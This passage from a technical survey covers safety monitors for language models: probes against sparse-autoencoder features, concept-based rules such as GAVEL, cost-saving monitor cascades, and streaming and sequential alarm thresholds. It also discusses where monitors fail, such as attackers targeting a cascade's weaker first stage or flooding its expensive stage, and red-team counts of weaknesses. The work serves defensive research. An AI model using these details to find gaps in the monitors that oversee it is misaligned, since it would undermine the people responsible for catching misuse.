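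Kantamneni and colleagues also found a likely explanation for the earlier success. When both kinds of classifier read only the last token, features won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only the last one. Adding ordinary probes that learn how much weight to give each token lowered the figure to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage of features had come from reading more of the text.

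Tillman and Mossing are more favourable to features. On harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, their feature-based classifiers beat probes on the last token's raw activation when training data was plentiful. But they did not test ordinary probes that learn to weight every token, so their comparison may have the same flaw. They also tested classifiers trained on English text on other languages, and classifiers trained on single messages on conversations. In two of the four comparisons, features generalised worse than raw activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that features also did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They said the team was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

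These comparisons mostly use AUROC, so they do not show which method catches more at a tolerable false positive rate. In one case on a benchmark of refusals, Gao found that AUROC fell while detection at a 10% false-positive setting improved. Features could therefore compare better or worse at strict thresholds than these AUROC results suggest.

Reviewers can also trust labels too much. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms". It picked out English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC dropped to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. A reviewer who relied on the label would overestimate the monitor. Another feature identified places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a reviewer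 who relied on that label might discard a good detector.

Features are more clearly useful for checking a monitor before deployment. On a dataset of human-written and AI-written text, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A classifier trained on that dataset would have learned to detect these endings instead of AI writing. They also found this fault in the dataset using an ordinary probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. The fault was easier to find with features because tools for labelling them already exist.

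Developers can act on such discoveries without training a new dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance, then refitted the classifier using only the best ones. This raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but a third task needed all eight. Even the improved classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

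### Rules made of concepts

A monitor can use readable concepts without a sparse autoencoder. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, chose 23 concepts, such as "threaten", "taxation" and "personal information", and trained a small recurrent network to recognise them in a model's activations. For each concept, GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short examples. The monitored model then had to revise each example while thinking about the concept, and GAVEL recorded its activations as it wrote. Staff combine the concepts into rules:

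tax scam = threaten AND taxation

phishing = create content AND (tell the user to click OR ask the user to provide something OR personal information)

The concepts don't have to occur in the same token. GAVEL keeps a record of every concept that has appeared in the conversation, so a threat in one message and a mention of tax in another are enough to trigger the first rule.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral 7B with nine kinds of misuse. Each kind had 100 harmful test conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, all written by GPT-4.1. They compared GAVEL with a classifier trained on the same model's activations to recognise each kind of misuse directly.

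| Average over nine kinds of misuse | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for each kind of misuse | 0.97 | 7% |
| GAVEL | 0.99 | below 1% |

The difference was greatest for phishing, where the direct classifier wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations and GAVEL flagged none. The training examples were in English, but the rules also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, with recall between 86% and 98% in tests of four kinds of misuse. Mistral took 31.8 milliseconds per token, and GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to that.

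On more ordinary conversations, the false positive rate was 0.8% for one set of dialogues but 8.8% for UltraChat, a collection of general chatbot conversations. A service with 10,000 conversations like UltraChat's a day would get about 880 false alarms. Long conversations can add to this problem because none of the nine rules contains a NOT. As more concepts appear, a rule's verdict can change from "harmless" to "harmful" but never back.

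Checking one concept can be enough to show that a rule isn't met. Suppose each concept had its own detector, and the server had time to run only one of the two that the tax scam rule needs. If the "taxation" detector found nothing, the rule could not be true so far, whatever the "threaten" detector found. If 1% of conversations mention tax, this check would settle the other 99%. Verdicts on the remaining 1% would be visibly incomplete, which is safer than a partial sum that looks like a final score. GAVEL can't save time this way, because its network computes all 23 concepts together. The saving would be tiny with linear detectors, but it could matter if each detector were a language model.

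GAVEL's results support dividing a harm into concepts, but they provide little evidence about sparse autoencoders, which Rozenfeld and colleagues did not use. A developer could train 23 linear probes and connect them with the same rules. Staff could still see which concepts had triggered an alarm and change the rules without retraining anything. Only a new concept would need new examples and training. For harms that somebody can describe in advance, this seems preferable to training a large sparse autoencoder. Tillman and Mossing had to train theirs on 136 billion tokens, then on another 7.7 billion to adapt it to chat. A sparse autoencoder is still better for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

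A reviewer can understand a rule only if its terms are understandable. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes software that automatically derives rules from a network's neurons. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a typical rule lists upper and lower limits for about a dozen numbered neurons. Three example rules were right 80% to 100% of the time on new images but covered only 18% to 78% of the relevant cases. A program can sometimes prove that such a rule holds for a whole region of inputs, which is a stronger guarantee than any test of GAVEL provides. But a reviewer would learn no more from a list of numbered neurons than from the pairs in a polynomial.

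### Tools for after the alarm

Some interpretability methods are too slow to run on every request but could help staff investigate requests that a monitor has flagged. An attribution graph, for example, traces which features influenced later features and, through them, the model's output. Building one requires computing features at many layers. With 65,536 features at each of 60 layers, encoding alone would take about 78% as much computation as the model's forward pass. People then have to interpret the graph. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) called finding such circuits potentially "labor-intensive", and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) described searching through so many small units as a problem of scale. Neither gives a time per case. If each case took an analyst half an hour, the 278 daily alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 requests would require 139 hours of work a day.

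Other methods describe activations in words. Tillman and Mossing mention a 2024 method by Pan and colleagues that lets an analyst ask open questions about a model's internal state. A model writes each answer token by token, so a 50-token description of what may be a single activation takes at least 50 forward passes from a model as large as the one under investigation. That is practical for a few suspicious tokens but not for all traffic. The description is also another model's output and may be wrong.

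A quicker follow-up is to show the model the flagged text again with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and run a probe on the last activation before the answer. Tillman and Mossing found that this needed less training data than their other probes and generalised well. If the question comes after the text, the model can process the text once and reuse that work for every question. For a 1,000-token conversation and ten questions of 30 tokens each, the model processes 1,300 tokens, compared with 10,300 if each question came before the text.

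Operators don't need to store activations for any of these investigations. At 60 layers, a 1,000-token conversation produces about 645 megabytes of activations, while its text takes up a few kilobytes. Activations depend only on the text and the model, so staff can recover them, apart from small rounding differences, by running the same model on the saved text. To do this, they need to keep the exact version of the model and all the text it processed, including the system prompt.

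## When should a monitor spend more on an input?

An operator who can run a thorough check on only some requests needs a rule for choosing them. Operators usually use a cascade, a sequence in which each monitor uses more compute than the one before and only some inputs go on to the next. In the cascades most relevant here, a probe screens all requests, and a language model reads the text of those for which the probe's result is inconclusive.

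### Two thresholds

The operator sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade clears any request below the lower threshold, flags any request above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model for a second check. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.95, it clears a request that scores 0.03, flags one that scores 0.98, and sends one that scores 0.4 to the language model.

Every request incurs the cost of the probe, c₁, but only deferred requests incur the cost of the language model, c₂. If d is the deferral rate, the share of requests that the cascade defers, the expected cost per request is

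cost = c₁ + d·c₂.

For recall, let a be the share of harmful requests that the probe flags and m the share that it mistakenly clears. The remaining share, 1 − a − m, goes to the language model, which catches a fraction r₂ of it. So

recall = a + (1 − a − m)·r₂.

Even if r₂ is 1, recall is only 1 − m. A better language model can't catch a harmful request that the probe has confidently cleared, because it never receives that request.

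Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the probe costs a thousandth as much as the language model. The probe sorts the requests like this:

| | Cleared | Deferred | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 700 | 200 |
| Harmless | 948,900 | 50,000 | 100 |

The language model then catches 630 of the 700 deferred harmful requests and wrongly flags 500 of the 50,000 deferred harmless ones. The deferral rate is 5.07%, so the average compute per request is 0.001 + 0.0507 = 0.0517 language-model checks. Recall is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 83%, and a perfect language model would raise it only to 90%.

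The operator could lower the clearing threshold to send half of the 100 missed requests to the language model. Because harmful requests are rare, this might also send it another 100,000 harmless ones. The table compares this policy with the original cascade and with running the language model on every request.

| Policy | Cost, in language-model checks | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
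| Cascade | 51,700 | 830 | 600 |
| Cascade with a lower clearing threshold | 151,750 | 875 | 900 |
| Language model on every request | 1,000,000 | 920 | 1,500 |

The original cascade uses about 62 checks per harmful request caught. The next 45 catches take about 2,200 checks each, and the last 45 about 19,000 each. The cascade also raises fewer false alarms than the language model alone, because the language model never checks the harmless requests that the probe clears.

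r₂ has to be measured on deferred requests, which are usually harder than average. In the example, the language model catches 92% of all harmful requests but 90% of the deferred ones, and in practice the gap could be much larger. Developers can overstate the performance of a monitor or a *PACE*-style serving system if they combine its deferral rate with accuracies averaged over all requests.

*PACE* (2026) describes one such serving system, which sends questions in a dialogue service to ways of answering that use fewer or more resources. *UCCI* (2026) studies a pair of models that extract camera settings from photo searches. It avoids the error by running every test query through the actual cascade and recording the output.

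A cascade is only crudely interruptible. If the language model runs out of time on a deferred request, the operator has only the probe's score, which was inconclusive. In the example, releasing all the deferred requests would let through 700 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and blocking them all would stop 50,000 harmless ones.

### The prototypes of 2025

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a cascade to find conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used synthetic examples to train probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, then tested the probes on six other datasets. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the compute. At a false positive rate of 1%, however,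 the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

The cascade ranks conversations by probe score, sends a chosen percentage around the median to a language model, and averages the two monitors' scores for those. If the operator chooses 40%, the language model checks the conversations between the 30th and 70th percentiles. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B checking 40% of conversations, the cascade did as well as that model checking all of them. Adding a language model with only 1 billion parameters also helped, even though it was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. No cascade clearly beat the strongest language model, but some came close with much less compute.

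Deferring around the median made sense on these test sets because half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the two classes. It would fail on traffic where only 1% of conversations are high-stakes. A perfect probe would rank all of those in the top percentile, so a band centered on the median would have to cover more than 98% of traffic before the language model received any of them. Operators of real services therefore need thresholds on the score itself, or a band much nearer the top of the ranking.

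A small amount of real traffic can also improve the probe. In a blog post on the same work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, June 2025) compared several first stages for a cascade at Anthropic. Each used a single threshold, clearing inputs that scored below it and sending the rest to a large classifier that detects requests for help with biological weapons. One candidate was a linear probe that scores every token, smooths the scores and keeps the highest. Another was a copy of the main model's last layer, retrained as a classifier that takes the main model's activations as input.

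The probe detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. The retrained layer did slightly better than a classifier that used 25% as much. When either was used as a first stage, it cut the large classifier's compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy.

Whether the probe or the retrained layer is the better first stage depends on the compute budget. The true compute figures are confidential, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used illustrative figures of 0.1% of the main model's compute for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. Suppose the large classifier uses as much compute as the main model and the total budget is 5% of that amount. An operator can then defer 4.9% of harmless requests to the large classifier with the probe, but only 0.75% with the retrained layer. The probe was the better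 first stage at budgets this small, even though it was less accurate alone.

At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since the probe cleared many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged. They also warn that the gain may disappear when attackers target the cascade, because attackers would need to fool only the weaker stage. They tested the cascade on a fixed set of prompts, some of which people had written to defeat other classifiers.

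Two systems from January 2026 have superseded these prototypes. Google DeepMind tested one on a wider range of inputs, and Anthropic tested the other on live traffic and against people trying to defeat it.

### Gemini: choosing the thresholds

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade from a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash and a second copy of a Gemini model, which they prompted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes based on their research, but their results for the cascade come from test sets.

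To choose thresholds, they weighted each error rate by how serious they judged that kind of mistake to be. The weights were 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate on attacks, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless questions about cybersecurity. They then minimised the weighted average of these error rates. With these weights, a change that wrongly flags another 0.1% of ordinary requests is worthwhile only if it reduces the miss rate on a set of attacks by more than one percentage point, since 50 × 0.1 = 5 × 1.

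A cascade has two thresholds, which can be paired in many ways. Kramár and colleagues start by deferring every request to the language model, then return requests to the probe from the two ends of its ranking. The probe labels the lowest-scoring requests harmless and the highest-scoring ones harmful. At each step, the method takes requests from whichever end adds less error per language-model call avoided. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies a request that the language model would have got wrong. The resulting curve shows the lowest error the cascade can reach for each number of language-model calls.

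Kramár and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04% on the test sets, and the probe alone had 2.64%. The best cascade had a lower error than either and deferred about 8% of requests. Elsewhere in the paper, they state that a cascade beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost.

The 8% deferral rate and the one-fiftieth cost can't describe the same setting if deferred requests cost as much as others. By the formula, deferring 8% of requests costs at least 8%, or about a twelfth, of running Flash on everything, while a fiftieth corresponds to deferring about 2%. Most likely, the figures come from two settings of the same cascade, which is already slightly better than Flash at 2% deferral and performs best at 8%. The 8% setting could also cost less than a twelfth if the deferred prompts were much shorter than average, since some of the test prompts ran to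 about a million tokens. However, an appendix gives a deferral rate of about 3%, not 8%, for the lowest-error setting. An operator planning capacity would be safer to assume a twelfth.

The cascade's advantage over Flash is also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals that overlap for most settings, and they caution against relying on the apparent order of the methods. For the probe, the intervals reflect how much the result could change if they trained another 100 versions and again picked the best on validation data. For Flash, they reflect the limited number of test prompts. The curve showing the cascade's best setting also comes from the test data, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. So the evidence that a cascade can roughly match Flash for much less money is stronger than the evidence that it beats Flash.

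As a second stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the less expensive Flash at every point on the curve, even though Kramár and colleagues counted Pro's reasoning tokens as free. Pro missed 16% of short attack prompts, compared with 8.6% for Flash.

### Constitutional Classifiers++: making the first stage almost free

Anthropic's earlier safeguard used one classifier to read prompts and another to read responses in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads each response together with its prompt. This made the safeguard harder to defeat but raised its compute by 50%, because a larger model now read the responses.

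They then built two cascades to use less compute. The table shows how each system did on live traffic and in tests by people Anthropic paid to look for weaknesses. A serious weakness is a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction.

| System | Compute (earlier safeguard = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts |
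|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier safeguard | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

In the cascade of two classifiers, the first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per input, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the cascade needed less than half the compute of running the larger classifier on everything. The rest of the saving came mainly from a newer, more efficient second-stage model, which alone cut compute by a factor of three.

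The first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, so deferring fewer requests would have saved little. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced that stage with a linear probe on all of the main model's layers. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic deferred, the formula gives 0.055, a reduction by a factor of 7.9, which matches the fall from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table.

This cascade has no upper threshold, so the probe can't refuse a request on its own. It also keeps the probe's score after deferral. The final score is

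0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score),

where both are raw scores before the sigmoid function. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, slightly on the harmless side of zero. In tests on saved conversations, combining a probe with a classifier reduced successful attacks much more than combining two classifiers. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated with each other than those of the two classifiers.

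The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the earlier safeguard's cost, not of the cost of running the model that serves users. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version of the safeguard added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the earlier safeguard in the table cost about the same, the new one would add about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%). Anthropic estimates roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

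The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic compares it with the 0.38% it reported for the first version, a drop of 87%. The table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The cascade of two classifiers refused 360 exchanges per million and the probe version refused 500, so the probe version's first stage, which uses less compute, may have slightly increased refusals.

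The results are less clear on whether the probe version is more robust. It had the fewest serious weaknesses per attempt, but the counts are very small. If it were only as robust as the cascade of two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would reveal at most one serious weakness about half the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds of testing. However, the large saving in compute caused no obvious loss of robustness in about 1,700 hours of attempts.

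Results on saved data can exaggerate how much compute a cascade saves. On a set of past conversations, a cascade with a probe outperformed the classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. On live traffic, a deferral rate of 5.5% means the cascade uses about an eighteenth of the classifier's compute.

### Uncertainty is a proxy for the value of checking

Both thresholds rest on the idea that a second check is most useful when the probe is unsure. Under the stopping rule for anytime algorithms, a monitor should continue only if the expected improvement is worth more than the cost. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the equivalent rule for a cascade of two classifiers. It should defer an input x if

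P(second is right about x) − P(first is right about x) > c,

where c is the cost of the second check, on the same scale as the gain in accuracy. A confidence threshold uses only the first classifier's probability of being right, and ignores the second's.

Suppose c is 5 percentage points and the cascade defers any request on which the probe is less than 90% confident.

| Type of request | Probe's confidence | Probe's accuracy | Language model's accuracy | Gain from deferring | Deferred? |
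|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual phrasing | 55% | 55% | 95% | 40 points | Yes |
| Ambiguous even to experts | 55% | 55% | 55% | None | Yes |
| Language missing from the training data | 98% | 60% | 90% | 30 points | No |

The threshold handles the unusual phrasing correctly, wastes compute on the ambiguous requests and misses most of the benefit for the unfamiliar language. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify similar failures, showing that confidence can mislead when labels are noisy, when current inputs differ from the training data, or when the second classifier is a specialist that is accurate on only some kinds of input. Ranking inputs by the first classifier's confidence gives the best possible order for deferral if that confidence is accurate and the second classifier is equally accurate on every input.

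Poor calibration also causes problems in practice. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading students' work, in which a small model passed uncertain cases to a large one from the same company. The GPT and Claude cascades cut costs by 49% and 76%, with no statistically clear loss of agreement in the grades. The Gemini cascade cut costs by 81% but did measurably worse than the large model alone, because the small model's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes.

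Errors that both stages share are a separate problem. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how much a cascade gains by deferring the inputs with the lowest confidence, compared with deferring the same number at random. Averaged over all deferral rates, the gain in accuracy is

π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½).

Here π₁ and π₂ are the accuracies of the first and second models. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's confidence for predicting whether its own answer is right, and A₂ is the AUROC of that same confidence for predicting whether the second model's answer is right.

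Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time, the second 80%, and A₁ is 0.8. If the first model's confidence is unrelated to the second model's mistakes, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 0.21 × 0.3, or 6.3 percentage points. If both models tend to get the same inputs wrong, A₂ might also be 0.8. The gain then falls by 0.16 × 0.3, or 4.8 points, to 1.5 points, because the second model also gets many of the deferred inputs wrong. It is therefore useful that probes and text classifiers make different errors, in addition to probes needing little compute.

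Shared difficulty also limits the value of adding more stages. Bouchard tested cascades built from eight language models on five question-answering and coding benchmarks, with nine ways of measuring confidence. Two-model cascades beat the best single model within budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing three or more models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. A third model did help on four of the five benchmarks when simulated confidence scores reflected only whether the current model was right. The benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared. This is a reason to doubt that a long sequence of monitors would make a good anytime system, although Bouchard did not test safety monitors.

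Bouchard proved that when a cascade has several thresholds, the best settings give the same expected gain per unit of extra cost at each one. If spending another dollar would yield two more correct answers at one threshold but only one more at another, the operator should defer more at the first and less at the second.

An operator could also train a small model to predict the benefit of deferral directly. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that this helped considerably in cases where confidence fails. In Bouchard's tests, one such predictor gave the best two-model cascade on three benchmarks but the worst on another, so it is not a safe default. Training a predictor also requires labelled examples of the first stage's confident mistakes, which are hard to find. In the example with a million requests, the probe cleared 949,000, including 100 harmful ones. Sending a random 1% of the cleared requests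 to the language model would add 18% to the cascade's compute and catch about one harmful request. This check would not reveal mistakes that the language model also makes.

### Should the thresholds move with load?

With fixed thresholds, the number of deferred requests rises and falls with traffic. Suppose the service in the example receives its million requests in an hour, and the language model can check 60,000 an hour. The language model normally receives 50,700. If traffic doubles, it receives 101,400, and the queue grows by 41,400 an hour. After an hour, a newly deferred request has to wait about 41 minutes.

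The alternative is to raise the clearing threshold until the language model can keep up, which here means deferring 3% of requests instead of 5.07%. The queue stops growing, but the probe now decides more requests on its own. If the share of harmful requests that it clears rises from 10% to 20%, recall falls from 83% to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%. With 2,000 harmful requests in the hour, the cascade misses 520 instead of 340, and staff could not detect the increase from response times.

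Engineers have built several systems of this kind for purposes other than safety. *MultiTASC++* (2024) covers devices that share one large model on a server. When requests arrive faster than the server can process them, a scheduler changes the devices' rule for forwarding inputs. *CascadeServe* (2024) plans in advance which cascade to use for each range of traffic levels. Given a limit on delay, its software starts with the most accurate cascade for every range, then substitutes the next one down in compute wherever the delay would be too long.

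The router in *PACE* adjusts its thresholds only within intervals that the operator has set. It adjusts them only when conditions are changing, for instance when the request rate rises by more than half from one minute to the next, and for ten minutes afterwards. Keeping them fixed at other times makes the system's behaviour easier to predict.

Limits matter more for a monitor than for a dialogue service, where using less compute usually makes the answer only slightly worse. Users can craft inputs that use up the capacity of the compute-heavy stage, so a surge in deferred requests may be deliberate. An operator can measure recall on labelled requests at each threshold and forbid any threshold where recall falls below a chosen minimum. If that minimum were 80%, the service in the example could not raise its clearing threshold far enough to absorb the doubled traffic. It would need more capacity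 for the language model, or some users would have to wait.

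## How early in a response can a monitor raise an alarm?

A cascade selects which requests to examine more closely, but its result is of little use if the user has already read the harmful passage. When a monitor reads a response as the model writes it, the most important budget is the number of tokens it has read. The monitor produces a new score with every token, so its developers need a rule that combines the scores so far into one running value, and a threshold at which that value triggers an alarm.

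### Combining scores as they arrive

Let sₜ be a probe's raw score for token t, before the sigmoid function. Kramár and colleagues compare probes that use these rules:

| Rule | Running value after token t | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + (sₜ − Mₜ₋₁)/t | The mean and the token count |
| Exponential moving average | Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁, with E₀ = 0 | The average and its highest value so far |
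| Hard maximum | Hₜ = max(Hₜ₋₁, sₜ) | The highest score so far |
| Maximum of rolling means | Rₜ = max(Rₜ₋₁, mean of the last w scores) | The last w scores and the highest mean |
| Attention weighting | Aₜ = Σⱼ e^(aⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ) | Two numbers per head |

The first four take little compute to update, but attention weighting appears to take more. For each token j, an attention probe computes a value vⱼ and a number aⱼ that determines how much weight the value gets. Each such pair of calculations is called a head, and a probe adds up the results of several heads. Every new token changes each earlier token's share of the total weight, so the monitor seems to need all the earlier tokens again.

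Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. The monitor stores the total weight so far, Zₜ, and the weighted average, Aₜ. When the next token arrives, it computes

Zₜ₊₁ = Zₜ + e^(aₜ₊₁), β = e^(aₜ₊₁)/Zₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + β(vₜ₊₁ − Aₜ),

and discards the activation. Suppose nine tokens with a weight of 1 each have an average value of −2, and the tenth has a weight of 3 and a value of 6. Then Z rises from 9 to 12, β is 3/12, and the average rises from −2 to −2 + 0.25 × 8 = 0. An unweighted mean would have risen only to −1.2. The cost per token stays the same however long the text is. The method would fail for a probe with several layers of attention, which would have to go back to earlier tokens.

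To see how the rules differ, suppose a response uses an alarming word innocently at token 3 and turns harmful at token 6. The moving average uses α = 0.5, the same value Kramár and colleagues use.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | −2 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Moving average | −1 | −1.5 | 1.25 | −0.38 | −1.19 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
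| Hard maximum | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the hard maximum raises an alarm at token 3, before anything harmful has appeared, and would have done so even if the response had stayed harmless. The moving average raises its alarm at token 8, the third harmful token. The mean would need another 20 tokens with a score of 2 to reach the threshold, and in a long text it might never reach it.

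An alarm that stops the response can't be withdrawn, so whether the monitor raises one depends on the highest running value the response reaches, whichever rule the monitor uses. A threshold that suits the mean of a finished response is therefore usually too low for a running mean that the monitor checks at every token, because the mean of the first few tokens fluctuates much more than the mean of 500.

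Rules that react to single tokens raise more false alarms on long texts. Kramár and colleagues tested attention probes with 20 heads, using thresholds set on short prompts. When the probe used each head's highest single value, it wrongly flagged 19% of long prompts from ordinary traffic and missed none of the long attacks. With rolling means over ten tokens, it wrongly flagged 0.4% of the ordinary prompts and missed 15% of the attacks. With ten heads, the two rules wrongly flagged 0.5% and 0.4% of ordinary prompts, so the false alarm rate depends on the probe as well as the rule.

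### Repeated checks multiply false alarms

Suppose each check has a probability p of wrongly flagging a harmless response. If the checks are independent, the response passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, this gives 23% after five checks, the 40% after ten that Gao calculated, and 64% after twenty. If the checks are not independent, the chance can be as low as p, when they always fail together, or as high as np (capped at 1), when they never do. Scores for neighbouring tokens tend to fail together because they come from almost the same text, so the true figure is usually well below the one for independent checks. An operator has to measure it on whole responses.

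The formula still gives a sense of scale. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over 500 independent checks, p would have to be about 0.01% per token. At the same threshold, a 5,000-token response would have a 40% chance of a false alarm.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers trained on complete responses by having them check the text so far after every token. A classifier with 1.5 billion parameters wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless responses when it checked each one only at the end, and 20.8% when it checked after every token. For a classifier with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 6.7% to 36.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the mismatch between training on finished text and checking unfinished text. Repeated checking must also contribute, because one false alarm is enough to stop a response, but the experiment doesn't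 separate the two causes.

One simple remedy is to wait for several flagged tokens before stopping. Li and colleagues call this delay-k, where k is the number required. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one token in a thousand, independently. In a harmless response of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one flag is 39%, but the chance of three or more is 1.4%. In practice, flags tend to cluster, so the gain is smaller. With a monitor that Li and colleagues trained for the task, raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from 99% to 91%.

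### Sequential tests

Statisticians dealt with this problem long before language models. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised a test for inspectors who examine items from a batch one at a time and want to stop as soon as they have enough evidence. Applied to a monitor, the test tracks the ratio

Mₜ = P(scores so far, if the response is harmful) / P(scores so far, if it is harmless).

The monitor classifies the response as harmful when Mₜ rises above an upper limit, and as harmless when Mₜ falls below a lower one. For a false positive rate of α and a miss rate of β, the limits are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 10%, they are 18 and 0.105.

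Suppose a probe flags each token independently, with a probability of 30% in harmful responses and 10% in harmless ones. Each flagged token multiplies the likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each unflagged token multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Three flags in a row raise the ratio from 1 to 27, which is enough for an alarm.

The lower limit is risky in a monitor, because a response that starts harmlessly can turn harmful later. Without it, the monitor keeps reading until the response ends or the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The chance that a harmless response ever reaches 1/α is at most 5%, however long the response is, because the ratio does not rise on average in harmless text. In the example, its expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 = 1. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a one in twenty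 chance of ever having £20.

Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because its limit on false alarms holds whenever someone stops it. This guarantee is weaker than an anytime algorithm's, since it doesn't cover how many harmful responses the test has caught by then.

The guarantee also requires the correct ratio, which developers have to estimate. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested e-valuator, which trains a separate classifier for every step to estimate the ratio from all the scores so far. On one language model, its anytime-valid version exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. A second version stayed within its limits. It keeps the estimated ratio but sets the alarm threshold from the highest values the ratio reaches on saved examples of good responses.

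### The CRC Monitor

If developers are going to calibrate on saved examples anyway, they may not need the ratio. The CRC Monitor of Schirmer and colleagues, named after conformal risk control, applies one threshold to the latest score. A separate model, the verifier, reads the text so far and gives a probability sₜ that the response is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time that

sₜ < λ.

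Calibration consists of choosing λ. The developers collect n safe responses, run the verifier on every step of each, and count the responses that would set off an alarm at any step. If R(λ) is the share that would, they choose the largest λ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable false positive rate for whole responses. The extra 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin, equivalent to adding one more safe response to the sample and assuming that the monitor wrongly flags it.

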